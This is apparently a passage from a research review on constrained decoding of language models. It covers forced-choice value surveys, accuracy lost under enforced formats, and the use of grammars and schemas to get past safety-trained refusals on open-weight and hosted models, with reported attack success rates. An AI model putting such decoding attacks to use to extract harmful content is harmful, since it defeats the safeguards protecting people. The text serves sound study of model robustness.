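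Forcing a choice can also make a weak preference look firm. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. When the researchers ranked each model's values using only the decisive answers, the rankings matched its forced choices in practical dilemmas much better than rankings made without the neutral options. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained. Forced answers are informative where a preference is strong, but an observer who sees only forced answers can't tell which preferences are strong.

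Even two political tests can give different results. Joel P. (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, notes that earlier questionnaires had placed models left of centre. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes were closest to the recommendations of centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. The decoding method also affects results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that always taking the most probable token gave a significantly different picture of how closely a model's values resembled people's than sampling did.

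Researchers disagree on the direction of these distortions. *GYROval* (2026) contrasts two studies. In one, models' choices looked almost random after correction for option order. In the other, cultural differences became stronger once the fixed options were removed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed choices as a consistent basis for comparing many models, as long as nobody mistakes the result for unconstrained political reasoning.

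A mask works best for some purposes. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used ten open-weight models to generate 32 million simulated survey answers and predict how real people in the United States and Germany had responded. Methods that restricted the output to valid options predicted individual answers best overall. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, restricted answers were also about as stable as free ones when the options changed order or labels (0.74 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). In this task, the human answer was always among the options, and the study was not trying to find out what the model itself would say.

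The surveys thus support the reply that the model was compelled, but only against conclusions about what a model is inclined to do. Unlike a forced opinion, which is useful only for what it reveals about the model, a forced set of instructions can work for whoever receives it, even if the model would never have offered it freely.

### Valid answers that are wrong

Forced instructions may not work, because constraints can lower their quality. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a final answer in JSON. Under the mask it returned 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

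Reddy and colleagues measured how much of such a loss comes from the mask and how much from asking for the format. The table shows the share of correct answers on MATH500, a set of math problems. In the last column, the model first wrote an unconstrained draft that it could consult while producing the constrained answer.

| Model size | Plain prompt | Format requested | Format requested and enforced | Free draft, then enforced format |
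|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute the further drop to the rescaling of probabilities. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1 / Z), where Z is again the share of probability that the mask leaves. The distortion is zero if the mask removes nothing and grows as Z shrinks.

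By this measure, forcing the sports assistant to name a team causes a distortion of 3.5 when it would have declined 97% of the time, and 8.1 after the stronger training. But the order of the two teams stays the same, so a large distortion doesn't by itself mean a worse answer. Another, simpler explanation for the lost accuracy may be that a format with room only for the final answer prevents the model from working through the problem first. The draft gives it room to do so.

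The draft recovered between a third and nearly all of the performance lost to enforcement. This remedy may not work for harmful requests, because a safety-trained model could use the draft to refuse. The experiments covered only mathematics, logic and summaries.

Code can go wrong in a similar way. In an example from Biagiola and colleagues, a model had to count palindromes and began to call a function named "isPalindrome", which it would normally have defined further down. The TypeScript constraint didn't support calls to functions defined later. The model had already written "is", so it completed the name as "isNaN", an existing function that checks for something else. The program passed every type check but gave wrong results.

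Such cases explain only part of the drop in performance. The constraint lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's success rate by ten points, but less than three of those points came from programs that compiled and then failed their tests. The rest came from programs that didn't compile, many of which were unfinished. The share of programs that compiled fell from 98.1% to 90.9%.

Constraints also don't always reduce quality. Biagiola and colleagues had models write files in TOML, a simple format for software settings. A grammar that covered the whole format raised exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters and made no difference for one with 80 billion. When they changed the grammar to forbid an optional space before each equals sign, the larger model's exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Almost all of those failures were answers that reached a time or length limit, so they aren't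 examples of valid but wrong output.

This affects how researchers should count harmful answers. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful-looking answers to 100 requests when it writes freely, and 90% of them would work. Under a constraint it gives 80, of which 40% would work. The attack success rate has quadrupled, but the number of working answers has risen only from 18 to 32. A count based on appearance would exaggerate the increase in harm, though harm would still have increased. In the malicious-code experiments, the judge's stricter measure rose along with the ordinary one on most models, so poor answer quality can't account for those results.

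A useless answer under a constraint doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the constraint itself can make answers worse. The 7B model in the table solved 71% of the problems with a plain prompt and 44% under the mask, so someone who saw only the masked answers would have underestimated its ability.

### What control of decoding adds to fine-tuning

A forced answer that works adds to the danger only if the person who obtained it couldn't have got it as easily another way. Anyone who controls the decoding of an open-weight model also has its weights, and can usually remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

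Applying a decoding rule is easier than fine-tuning a model. It needs no training examples and little computation beyond running the model, and widely used software already builds the masks. Fine-tuning needs suitable data, some knowledge of training and usually more memory than running the model does. But one person can fine-tune a model for everyone else, and using an altered copy, like those Kumar and colleagues started their experiments with, takes no more skill than using the original.

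Fine-tuning also tends to produce harmful answers more often than constrained decoding does. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, briefly fine-tuning Llama-2-7B produced them far more often than fixing the first 40 tokens did, though this comparison is only a rough guide because fixing the opening is different from applying a grammar. The fine-tuned model can also answer in whatever form suits the request, without the losses that a mask may cause. For open-weight models, constrained decoding therefore probably adds little risk overall. It matters most when a model is too large for the user to train, or so new that nobody has published an altered copy.

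Users can't change the weights of a hosted model, and the provider controls any fine-tuning service, so a schema or grammar may be one of the few ways to get past a refusal. In the malicious-code experiments, a grammar roughly tripled the average attack success rate on hosted models. Much of that increase could be new risk for a closed model such as GPT-5, but anyone can download the weights of GPT-OSS-120B, so attacking a hosted copy mainly saves the cost of hardware.

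### Easy to remove, still there, or impossible to protect

People who call safety training fragile may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Researchers who report forced answers may mean that refusals are easy to remove. A refusal rate of zero proves nothing when the decoding rule excludes refusals, because the rule guarantees that result. To support the claim, researchers have to show how little access, money and skill a user needs to impose such a rule, and whether the model then complies or gives some other harmless answer. This evidence is strong for open-weight models and for hosted models that accept grammars.

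People may also cite a forced answer as evidence that harmful knowledge remains in the model. This requires that the output is correct, that someone has checked it by a stricter method than reading it, and that the essential content came from the model rather than the prompt, the options or the template. The WMDP results partly meet this standard, since the models selected correct answers to questions they had refused. A useful control would be a model whose developers had kept the material out of pretraining. If it did as well on the same forced questions, the format would be revealing the answers. The comparison should also include what a person could find without any model, because a model adds little danger by supplying knowledge that a quick search would find.

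The strongest claim is that no safety training could prevent harmful answers under constrained decoding. Successful attacks can't establish this, because they show only that particular models failed, and a single robust counterexample would refute it. CodeShield, which left few harmful answers under a programming grammar, is a partial counterexample. Evidence from a harmless task also counts against the claim. When Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B to write programs that their TypeScript constraint accepted, its success rate under the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, and its success rate without the constraint hardly changed. Training can evidently prepare a model for a constraint applied later. A full counterexample would be a defence that works in formats it wasn't trained on and against attackers who keep adjusting the constraint, while the model still answers legitimate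 requests.

Preference training can't prevent a harmful answer if the format permits only harmful answers, but what the model knows still affects the answer it gives. A model that never learned the material would have to guess.
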